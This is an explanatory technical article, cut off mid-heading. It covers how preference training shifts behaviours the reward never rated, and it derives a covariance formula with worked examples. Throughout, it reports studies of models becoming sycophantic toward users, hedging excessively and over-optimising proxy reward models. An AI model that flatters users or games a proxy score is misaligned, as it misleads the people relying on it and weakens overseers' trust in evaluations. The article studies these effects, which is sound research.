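# How optimising a rated objective shifts unrated behaviours in fine-tuned language models

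## What preference training rewards, and what counts as unrated

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant partly by training it on judgements of which answers are better. People or other models make these judgements, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. It also changes features of the answers that nobody judged. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,500 people's ratings of short chatbot replies. The model's opening replies then averaged 355 characters, up from 306 before training. No one had asked the raters about length, and the rated chatbots had been told to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

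A spillover is a change in an unrated behaviour that comes from optimising the rated objective, the score that training raises. A developer wants to predict which behaviours will shift, in which direction and by how much. To do that, the developer has to be precise about what the training rewards and what "unrated" means, because the word covers three quite different situations.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

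Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The base policy is the model before the preference training in question. It may already be fine-tuned. Kirk and colleagues, for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned on its own preference data.

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the procedure with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats it as canonical. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting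 model then generated four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison records which response the contractor preferred but not why, and two contractors comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. To fit it one needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden strength p, and a rater picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

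P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen; a one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all recorded pairs. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

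That loss has no term for helpfulness. If raters tend to choose text with some feature, such as correct facts, a warm tone or a bulleted list, a reward model that gives credit for the feature will usually predict their choices better than one that does not, so training pushes the reward model to give that credit. The instructions given to the raters affect the scores only through their choices.

In the last step the policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to solve

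maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained one favours responses that were improbable before. β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β makes training push harder towards reward. Many papers instead use β for the penalty coefficient, which is the inverse, so the 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used corresponds to β = 50 here. According to Lambert, this penalty was still the most popular way of keeping RLHF from changing the model too much in 2026. A shift towards longer answers and a shift towards truer ones are penalised equally if they move the distribution equally far. Maximising reward under this penalty has an exact solution, called exponential tilting, and the theory of spillover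 is based on it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)), so training widens the gap in probability between chosen and rejected responses, relative to the base policy. Kirk and colleagues trained their models with DPO and a personalised variant of it.

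GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses that scored above the group's mean more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The scores may come from a reward model, an AI judge with a written rubric, or a program that checks the answer.

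Best-of-N involves no training. It draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so N, rather than β, controls how far the outputs move from the base policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. This grows slowly, from about 1.8 at N = 16 to about 10 at N = 60,000.

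### Behaviours as numbers

Measuring a shift in behaviour requires a behaviour statistic g, which assigns a number g(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The number can be a word count, or it can be 1 if the response contains a hedge ("it depends", "there is no clear answer") and 0 if it does not. It can also measure agreement with what the user claims, a case that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in detail in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They use a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a response endorses the stance conveyed by the prompt, whether or not that stance is true. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view even where it is wrong, so to measure it they count agreement only on prompts whose stance is false. This excludes cases where a model agrees that the Earth is round, or makes a mistake when the user has expressed no view.

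The spillover in g is the mean of g under the trained policy minus its mean under the base policy, on the same prompts. For first replies in PRISM-X, it was 49 characters.

Length can be measured by counting characters, but hedging and agreement need a judge, which is now usually another language model. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Their preference-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving as a friend more than as a tool), 0.46 higher on specificity and 0.11 lower on opinionatedness. The grader's scores agreed closely across repeated runs, which shows that it is consistent, but they may still reflect a different idea of sycophancy from a person's.

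The choice of base policy matters just as much. Many training recipes now follow preference tuning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in several families of open models. In OLMo 3, on questions in mathematics and medicine, SFT added 8.0 percentage points to the rate at which the model gave in to a user and adopted a wrong answer, DPO added 2.2 and the final RLVR stage added 11.7. Comparing only the raw and finished models, and attributing the whole rise of about 22 points to human preferences, would overstate their contribution about tenfold.

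### Three senses of "unrated"

A behaviour may be unrated in three senses. It is unasked if nobody asked the raters about it, unintended if the designers did not intend to reward it, and unscored if changing it alone, in any response, would leave the reward the same. An unasked behaviour can still affect the reward, so the fact that raters were never asked about agreement does not show that agreement went unrewarded.

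Ratings can reflect behaviours that raters were not asked about. When 530 of the original raters returned to try the trained models, Kirk and colleagues asked them how much they liked each conversation, on a scale of 0 to 100. No question mentioned flattery. Yet each additional point of sycophancy on the grader's scale was associated with 2.25 more points of liking, with response length and the other three traits held constant. This is a correlation, and these ratings were collected two years after the ones used in training, so it does not directly measure what the training rewarded. But it is evidence against treating a behaviour as unrated just because no question asked about it. Response length provides further evidence. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores from reward models of the early RLHF period rose strongly with length.

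Preference training can reward a behaviour that developers did not intend. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues did not want this hedging, but suspected it arose partly because they had told their contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors then favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned the pattern. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the excessive hedging was unintended but rewarded, and the instructions came close to asking for it.

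People can disagree about which behaviours are unintended. Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer answer may be more informative, so length could be a legitimate thing to reward. Whether a behaviour is unscored depends only on the reward function, and researchers can check it by editing responses and scoring them again.

Training can change how often a model shows an unscored behaviour if that behaviour is correlated with a scored one. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of a model's answers to a question contain a worked example, and that the reward is one point for a worked example and zero otherwise. Suppose also that 60% of the answers with a worked example contain a hedge, against 20% of those without, so the base policy hedges 40% of the time. Hedging is unscored, since adding or deleting a hedge never alters the reward. Now apply best-of-N with N = 4, breaking ties at random.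 At least one of the four draws has a worked example in 15 cases out of 16, so 93.75% of the selected answers have one, and the rate of hedging rises by 17.5 percentage points to 0.9375 × 60% + 0.0625 × 20% = 57.5%.

Training against a reward model works in much the same way. As Lambert explains, RLHF ordinarily gives one score to the entire completion and treats all its words as parts of a single action. Training therefore reinforces or discourages whatever accompanies the scored feature as much as the feature itself. So even if adding or removing hedges doesn't change a response's reward, training may still change how much the model hedges.

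Clean examples from real training are harder to find. Opinionatedness in PRISM-X is a candidate. It fell slightly in the tuned models, although it had no detectable effect on how much people liked a conversation and a small positive effect on which model they ranked first. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a larger effect, with DPO on neutral data from real training pipelines making a model more inclined to agree with its user. However, the study did not thoroughly filter references to agreement out of the data, so some of the effect may come from agreement that the comparisons did reward. The RLVR stage of OLMo 3 is also suggestive, because sycophancy rose most under a reward that checks answers and does not use human preferences.

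### Spillover and over-optimisation

Spillover is easy to confuse with reward over-optimisation, in which the score continues to rise while the quality it stands for declines. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human rater. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion.

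Spillover can occur without the error in the proxy that over-optimisation depends on. If a reward model matched its raters perfectly, optimising against it would never make the result worse in the raters' judgement, however far the optimisation went. But agreement would still increase if the raters liked it, and so would hedging if good answers tended to come with hedges. Spillover can also begin earlier, with the first small amount of optimisation, when the intended quality is still improving. PRISM-X seems to be an example of this. People rated the two preference-tuned models 4 to 6 points higher than the original, and those models were also more sycophantic. The two problems can occur together, as when answers grow so long that the raters themselves would have preferred them shorter.

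Spillover is sometimes harmless or even useful. The 49 extra characters in PRISM-X amount to about eight words, which few readers will mind. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training data was in English and code was also rare in it. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated this with selected prompts but did not measure it. The same training also lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the updates.

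The same unrated behaviour can increase or decrease depending on what the training rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) drew 20 values at random from a large collection and used GRPO to train models to emphasise or suppress each one. Emphasising "self-expression" or "context-awareness" produced more sycophancy (inappropriate agreement with users) than suppressing it did, while emphasising "clinical precision" or "intellectual objectivity" produced less. In the main experiment, emphasising a value raised sycophancy above the level of a neutral training run for 19 of 20 values, but the researchers had picked values already known to go with sycophancy. The paper attributes the mixed results for the random values to their rubrics, some of which in effect reward agreement while others penalise it.

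## The covariance account of spillover

Since sycophancy can rise under one reward and fall under another, the direction of a spillover must depend on how the behaviour relates to the particular reward. Shapira and colleagues identified the relationship that matters in an idealised version of preference training. Suppose one draws many responses to a prompt from the base policy and records two numbers for each, the behaviour statistic g and the reward r. Their covariance is

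Cov(g, r) = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r].

A behaviour's covariance with reward is positive if responses with more of the behaviour tend to earn more reward, and negative if they tend to earn less. Weak optimisation increases behaviours with positive covariance and decreases those with negative covariance, whether or not anyone intended the change.

### The tilted policy

The argument starts from the objective that RLHF maximises. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation:

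J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Assume that π may be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it. Now consider the policy

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = E_base[e^(βr)].

This is exponential tilting. It multiplies each response's base probability by e^(βr), and the normaliser Z rescales the products so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

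r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y) / π_base(y)) + log Z(β)].

If one substitutes this expression for r in the objective, the base policy cancels and what remains is

J(π) = (1/β) · log Z(β) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_β is the unique maximiser.

Under this solution, if one response scores one point more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1. A response that the base policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because Z is multiplied by the same factor as each response's weight. Doubling the rewards and halving β also leaves it unchanged, so β has no absolute scale. Whether InstructGPT's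 β of 50 is large therefore depends on how widely its rewards varied within a prompt.

DPO uses the same rearrangement but does not need to compute log Z, which cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, only approximates the tilted policy π_β, and does so if it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network.

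### From the tilt to the shift

The mean of a behaviour under the tilted policy is E_base[g·e^(βr)] / Z(β). Subtracting the base mean and putting both terms over Z gives the spillover:

E_β[g] − E_base[g] = (E_base[g·e^(βr)] − E_base[g] · E_base[e^(βr)]) / Z(β) = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z(β).

This is Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1. It holds for any bounded behaviour statistic and any positive β, with no approximation. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the shift is approximately

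β · Cov_base(g, r).

The formula is the same for behaviours that the reward depends on and those that it does not. In the earlier hypothetical case of answers rewarded for worked examples, hedging was unscored but had a covariance of +0.1 with reward. An unscored behaviour remains unchanged at first order only if it is uncorrelated with everything that the reward depends on.

For larger β it helps to follow the policy as optimisation strengthens. Differentiating the logarithm of the tilted policy shows that log π_β(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E_β[r]. Responses that beat the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying this rate by π_β(y)·g(y) and summing over responses gives

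d/dβ E_β[g] = Cov_β(g, r).

The slope of a behaviour's mean at any β is the behaviour's covariance with reward under the policy tilted to that β, and the total shift is the integral of this covariance from zero to β. The covariance in the base policy gives only the starting slope, because the covariance changes as the mix of responses changes, and it can reverse sign under strong optimisation. Mean reward never falls as β rises, because its slope is the variance of reward, which cannot be negative.

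Developers often know how far training has moved a policy in KL divergence but not what β it effectively reached. For small β the divergence is about β²·Var(r)/2. Solving for β and substituting it into the first-order formula gives

shift ≈ corr(g, r) · sd(g) · √(2·KL),

where corr is the correlation and sd the standard deviation, both among the base policy's responses. If training rewarded the behaviour directly, the correlation would be 1. A behaviour that correlates 0.2 with reward therefore moves about a fifth as far as it would if it were the sole target, for the same KL divergence. The standard deviation matters just as much, since a model whose answers all have nearly the same length has little room to get longer by choosing among them.

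The approximation changes each response's probability by a fraction β·(r − E[r]). *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) obtains this kind of proportional rule by replacing the KL penalty with a quadratic one, the chi-squared divergence E_base[(π/π_base − 1)²]. For small changes, that divergence is about twice the KL divergence, which is why there is a 2 under the square root. If training used this penalty with the reward as its signal, the first-order formula would be exact until some response's probability reached zero.

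### A worked example

Suppose that a base policy has only four possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Words | Hedged | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | yes | 0.267 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 200 | no | 0.331 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 300 | yes | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 400 | no | 0.182 | 0.571 |

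The base policy averages 200 words, hedges 60% of the time and earns a mean reward of 0.7. The mean of length times reward is 0.3·200 + 0.2·300 + 0.1·2·400 = 200, so the covariance of length with reward is 200 − 200·0.7 = +60. Response C is the only hedged response with a positive reward, so the covariance of hedging with reward is 0.2 − 0.6·0.7 = −0.22. Optimisation should therefore make the answers longer and less hedged.

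| β | Words, first order | Words, exact | Hedged, first order | Hedged, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 231.6 | 49% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 320 | 325.6 | 16% | 19.7% |

At β = 0.5 the first-order estimates are nearly right. At β = 2 they still have the correct direction, but they understate the growth in length and overstate the fall in hedging. Both errors arise because the slope, which is the covariance with reward, changes with β. For length, the covariance rises from 60 at β = 0 to 66 at β = 1, then falls to 52 at β = 2, so its average over the interval is a little above its starting value. For hedging, it shrinks in magnitude from −0.22 to −0.21 and then to −0.15. It has to shrink eventually, because at the initial slope the rate of hedging would fall below zero before β reached 3.

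The estimate based on KL divergence is also accurate here. At β = 0.5 the divergence is 0.054, so √(2·KL) is 0.33. Length has a correlation of 0.94 with reward and a standard deviation of 100 words, so the predicted increase is 31 words, compared with an actual increase of 31.6. The same calculation gives a fall in hedging of 11.3 percentage points, compared with an exact figure of 11.2.

### Yes-or-no behaviours and best-of-N

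Many behaviours of interest are either present or absent, like hedging in the example. Let p be the base policy's rate of the behaviour. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among responses that show it, and m₀ the average among those that do not. Shapira and colleagues derive the shift as

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(β).

The averages m₁ and m₀ are exponential moments of the reward, and the shift is toward the kind of response with the larger one. For small β, m₁ − m₀ is about β times the reward gap, which is the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of response. In the example, hedged answers have a mean reward of 0.33 and unhedged ones 1.25. Multiplying the gap of −0.92 by 0.6·0.4 gives the covariance of −0.22 again.

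The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when the model is as likely to show the behaviour as not. With a reward gap of one point and β = 0.1, the rate rises by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 50%, but by only 0.1 points from 99%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, regardless of what the user believes, would show almost no increase in sycophancy. Strong optimisation can still make a rare behaviour common, because tilting multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by m₁/m₀. If that ratio reaches 50, a behaviour that began at 1% ends at about 34%.

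A researcher can estimate the reward gap efficiently by prompting a model to write equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing answers and comparing their rewards. Predicting the size of the shift also requires p, the rate at which the base policy agrees when it isn't prompted to agree or disagree. The balanced set contains no information about p.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. For each response, let U be the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher. A response at the 90th percentile of reward has U = 0.9. For it to be the one selected, one of the N draws must produce it and the other N − 1 must score no higher, so selection multiplies its probability by N·U^(N−1). The shift in any behaviour is then

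N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)).

With best-of-N sampling at N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes half as likely. Best-of-N depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so stretching the top of the reward scale would leave its output unchanged. The same stretch would shift a tilted policy further towards the highest-scoring responses.

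Shapira and colleagues' proof of this result assumes that the highest-scoring draw is always unique. The four-response example breaks that assumption, since two draws can tie. Breaking ties at random solves the problem if one assigns each response its average rank after the tie-break, which is 0.2 for A, 0.65 for B and C, and 0.95 for D. Best-of-2 then produces 248 words on average and hedges 42% of the time. (For larger N, one has to average U^(N−1) over the tie-break rather than U itself.)

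### Why the covariance belongs to a single prompt

All these formulas apply to one prompt at a time. To predict a shift over many prompts, one calculates the covariance within each prompt and then averages. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers any distribution of prompts. If the average within-prompt covariance is positive, the mean of the behaviour rises for every β up to some positive threshold, whose size the theorem does not specify.

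The correlation between behaviour and reward can have the wrong sign when it is computed over responses to all prompts together. For example, a model might be trained on two equally common prompts, an easy factual question and a hard proof, each with two equally likely answer lengths. Answers to the factual question earn a reward of 4 at 50 words and 5 at 150 words. Attempts at the proof earn 0 at 450 words and 1 at 550 words. Within each prompt, the longer answer earns one point more, and the covariance between length and reward is +25. The pooled correlation is −0.88, because the prompt with long answers has low rewards. Yet optimisation lengthens the answers to both prompts, by an average of about 12 words each at β = 0.5.

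The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

Cov(g, r) = E_x[Cov(g, r | x)] + Cov_x(E[g | x], E[r | x]).

In the example, the two parts are +25 and −400. The second part compares the average answers to different prompts, a comparison that training cannot act on. Training can make a long proof more probable than a short one, but it cannot replace the request for a proof with the factual question.

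When a reward model is learned from comparisons, the between-prompt covariance is not well defined, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 1,000 points to the score of every response to one prompt could greatly change the pooled correlation but would leave the within-prompt covariance unchanged. An audit that reports a correlation between length and reward across a whole dataset therefore provides little evidence about spillover unless it first subtracts each prompt's mean.

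GRPO already subtracts each group's mean reward, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts whose responses have similar scores. The relevant average for GRPO is therefore closer to the average of Cov(g, r)/sd(r) than to the average covariance.

Averaging over prompts can also hide changes in behaviour. If agreement scores higher than correction on half the prompts and lower by the same amount on the other half, the mean shift may be near zero even though the model becomes more sycophantic on the first half and less so on the second. A developer who cares about particular topics has to examine the covariance for each one.

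### Several behaviours at once

Rewards usually depend on several features of a response together. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of behaviours, r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, possibly plus a part unrelated to any of them. Let Σ be the matrix that contains the covariance of every behaviour with every other among the base policy's responses to the prompt. The vector of first-order shifts is then

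β · Σ · w.

A behaviour with zero weight in the reward still shifts if it covaries with a behaviour that has a nonzero weight. If the rewards in the four-response example are replaced with one point per 100 words, hedging has no weight. Length has a variance of 10,000, and its covariance with hedging is −20 because the longer answers are hedged less often. At β = 0.5, the formula predicts 50 more words and 10 percentage points less hedging. The exact changes are 55 words and 10 points. Keeping hedging constant to first order would require adding 0.83 points to the reward for each hedged answer.

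A regression of ratings on several traits estimates something like w, the effect of each trait with the others held constant. The PRISM-X estimate of how liking rose with sycophancy is an example. But Σw determines how far each trait shifts, and it includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the trait in the model's own answers. So a trait with a coefficient near zero may still shift a lot, and one with a positive coefficient may decrease if it usually comes with something that raters dislike.

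### The parallel with natural selection

Evolutionary biologists have used the same mathematics since about 1970, when George Price derived a general equation for selection. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, presents, the change in a population's average trait has two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄.

Here z is the value of the trait in an ancestor, w is the ancestor's fitness (its relative contribution of descendants), and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the difference between an ancestor's trait and the average trait of its descendants. The covariance term represents selection, and the other term covers everything else, including mutation and imperfect inheritance.

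Theorem 1 is the Price equation without the Δz term. The responses are the ancestors, e^(βr) is their fitness and Z is the average fitness. Training changes how often a response occurs but not what it contains. A 300-word answer still has 300 words afterwards, so Δz is zero. The term returns if one groups the responses into types. For example, if the types are "agreeing" and "disagreeing" and the trait is length, the average agreeing answer may get longer as training favours some agreeing answers over others.

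Critics of the Price equation, including the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, call it a tautology. They compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that winning means scoring one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity but argues that identities can reveal useful relations. A version of the criticism applies to spillover. For any two policies, provided that the base policy can produce every response that the new one can,

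E_π[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, π/π_base).

This is true by arithmetic, however the new policy was produced. The account also claims that real training makes π/π_base proportional to e^(βr), or close enough for the covariance with reward to predict the shift, and this claim could be false.

Plant and animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait changes others. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) describes a population in which individuals above a certain height do not reproduce. The breeding adults are shorter than average. Because height and weight are positively correlated, they are also lighter, even though weight had no effect on who could breed. The difference in mean traits between the breeding adults and the whole population equals the traits' covariance matrix times a vector called the selection gradient, which measures how selection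 acts on each trait directly. This product has the same form as Σ·w, and weight has an entry of zero in the gradient, just as hedging had in the reward.

A breeder then has to allow for inheritance. If some of the tall animals are tall because they were well fed, their offspring will not inherit that extra height, so the next generation shifts by less than its parents did. Tilting has no such loss, because the shift among the favoured responses is the whole shift in the policy. The closest biological equivalent of spillover is therefore the change among the selected parents, before they have offspring.

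Selection cannot change a trait, or a combination of traits, that does not vary. Gaydos and colleagues study such combinations as genetic constraints. A language model has similar constraints. If every longer answer from the base policy also contains proportionately more caveats, tilting cannot produce long answers without the extra caveats, even if the reward model would score such answers highly.

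Frank points out that the abstract Price equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection, because the covariance changes from one round to the next. The covariance in a language model also changes during optimisation, so its starting value alone is not enough to predict the full shift in g. A researcher who has kept the individual responses, and not only the averages, can estimate the shift at any β by weighting each sampled response by e^(βr) and recomputing the mean of g. This works well until β is so large that a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

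The parallel holds only insofar as training selects among existing responses. A gradient update changes parameters that all prompts share, so it can also alter answers to prompts outside the training set, an effect for which the tilting formula has no term.

### Response diversity

The account also covers a property that no single response has: how varied a model's answers are. Entropy measures this as

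H(π) = −E_π[log π(y)].

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one. It differs from length or hedging because the quantity being averaged, −log π(y), changes with the policy. The Δz in the Price equation is therefore no longer zero, but its average vanishes at first order because every gain in probability comes with an equal loss elsewhere.

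*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that entropy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of log π(y) with its own rate of change. Under tilting, log π_β(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E_β[r], so the first-order change in entropy is

−β · Cov_base(log π_base, r).

Optimisation makes answers more alike if the base policy's most probable responses also earn the most reward. If rare responses earn more, diversity increases at first. This happens in the four-response example, where D has the lowest probability and the highest reward. The covariance between log base probability and reward is −0.25, and entropy rises from 1.28 to 1.36 at β = 0.5. It then falls to 1.08 by β = 2 because D has become the dominant answer. The first-order formula predicts 1.78 at β = 2, which is above the maximum possible for four responses. The formula fails sooner for entropy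 than for length or hedging because the slope of entropy at a given β is −Cov_β(log π_base, r) − β·Var_β(r), and the variance term lowers entropy whatever the base policy.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the version that applies to successive training steps. A language model turns numerical scores called logits into probabilities. They assume, as a simplification, that training can adjust the logit of each action separately, where an action may be a single token or a whole response. To first order, a step then changes entropy by minus the covariance of log-probability with the change in the logits. The change in the logits depends on the algorithm:

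- Natural policy gradient raises each logit by η·A, where η is the learning rate and A, the advantage, is how far the action's reward exceeds the average. The change in entropy is −η·Cov(log π, A), which is the tilting formula with η in place of β.
- Ordinary policy gradient raises each logit by η·π·A, so actions that are already common move more. The change in entropy is −η·Cov(log π, π·A).

*No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that the advantage for a whole response differs from the reward only by a constant. The paper applies the covariance formula to training in which the reward is the model's own average log-probability per token. Reward and log-probability then rise together, so each update reduces entropy.

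π·A replaces A for other behaviours too, so one small step of ordinary policy gradient shifts g by about η·Cov(g, π·A). In the four-response example, length still rises and hedging still falls, but hedging falls by 0.43 percentage points for each added word, compared with 0.37 under tilting.

Cui and colleagues tested their result by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO. They treated each response as one action, computed the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt, and averaged over the batch. The covariance and the entropy lost at each step followed similar curves, starting high and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy prompts, where the model usually found the right answer. In runs with 11 base models on mathematics and programming, 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.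 The rewards checked only correctness, so the loss of diversity was a spillover.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) later found a much weaker relationship in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They recorded both forms of the covariance while training a mathematical version of the same model under five settings, and the rank correlations with the actual loss of entropy were generally small. They suspect the optimiser is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas their training used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. The two results are compatible if the covariance explains the broad decline in entropy but not the step-to-step fluctuations, which were large in Jin and colleagues' runs.

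Working with individual tokens is also difficult in practice. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a covariance formula for the expected change in entropy at each token position, but it cannot be computed under GRPO because unsampled tokens have no advantage. Whole responses avoid this problem because one can sample several and score them all.

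Interventions provide better evidence than the step-by-step correlations. Cui and colleagues proposed blocking the updates of a small share of tokens with high covariance, and Jin and colleagues compared this with blocking the same share of tokens chosen at random from those with positive advantages. The model's entropy was 0.018 after ordinary GRPO, 0.058 with random blocking and 0.209 with blocking by covariance, so high-covariance tokens contributed more to the loss of entropy than other rewarded tokens did. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the variety of word sequences in its responses fell along with entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

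## When the covariance account fails

Jin and colleagues recorded weak step-by-step correlations, which show that a real training run can depart from the theory. Some departures change only the size of a shift, while others reverse its direction or shift a behaviour that has no covariance with the reward. A developer who attributes such a shift to the reward may correct the wrong thing.

### Strong optimisation

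The first-order formula uses average rewards, but as optimisation gets stronger, its effect depends more on the highest rewards. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a prompt show some behaviour. Of these, 98% earn a reward of 0 and 2% earn a reward of 5, so their average is 0.1. The other half always earn 0.5. The reward gap is −0.4 and the covariance is −0.1, so according to the formula the behaviour should become rarer.

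| β | Share showing the behaviour, first order | Share, exact | Share earning a reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 49.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 47.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 70.5% | 53.0% |

The behaviour becomes rarer at first, but it is back at its starting level by about β = 0.57 and then rises quickly. At β = 1, a reward of 5 multiplies a response's weight by 148, while a reward of 0.5 multiplies it by only 1.6. The 1% of responses with the top reward therefore make up more than half of the output. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the behaviour always earns one point and a few of the other responses earn much more. The behaviour then becomes more common under weak optimisation and rarer under strong optimisation.

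The next term in the expansion gives some warning of a reversal:

shift ≈ β · Cov(g, r) + (β²/2) · Cov(g, (r − E[r])²).

The second covariance is positive when the behaviour's rewards lie further from the overall mean than other responses' rewards do. In the example it is +0.12, and the first is −0.1. With this term included, the formula still predicts a change in the wrong direction, to a share of 46% at β = 1, because most of the effect comes from higher powers of β, which the formula omits.

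Sampling makes the problem harder to detect. Shapira and colleagues estimated reward gaps from 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. If 2% of the agreeing responses had an exceptional reward, a sample of 64 would contain none of them 27% of the time, and the data would then show no sign of a reversal.

In this example, the behaviour's decline reverses much later under best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the size of the differences between them. The behaviour falls to 15% of selected responses at N = 16 and does not pass 50% until N = 69. A developer who uses best-of-N to preview training with less compute could therefore see the behaviour become rarer when training will make it more common.

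Rewards that are always 0 or 1, such as those from a program that checks answers, can't cause a reversal on a single prompt. For these rewards e^(βr) equals 1 + (e^β − 1)·r exactly, so e^(βr) and r always have the same sign of covariance with the behaviour. The average over prompts can still reverse. Suppose a behaviour appears in half of the answers to each of two questions. On the easy question, 80% of answers are correct, including all those that show the behaviour. On the hard one, 10% are correct, and none of the correct answers show the behaviour. The covariances between reward and behaviour are +0.1 and −0.05, so weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common on average. Very strong optimisation leaves only correct answers, so the behaviour's average rate falls from 50% to 31%.

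### Heavy-tailed rewards

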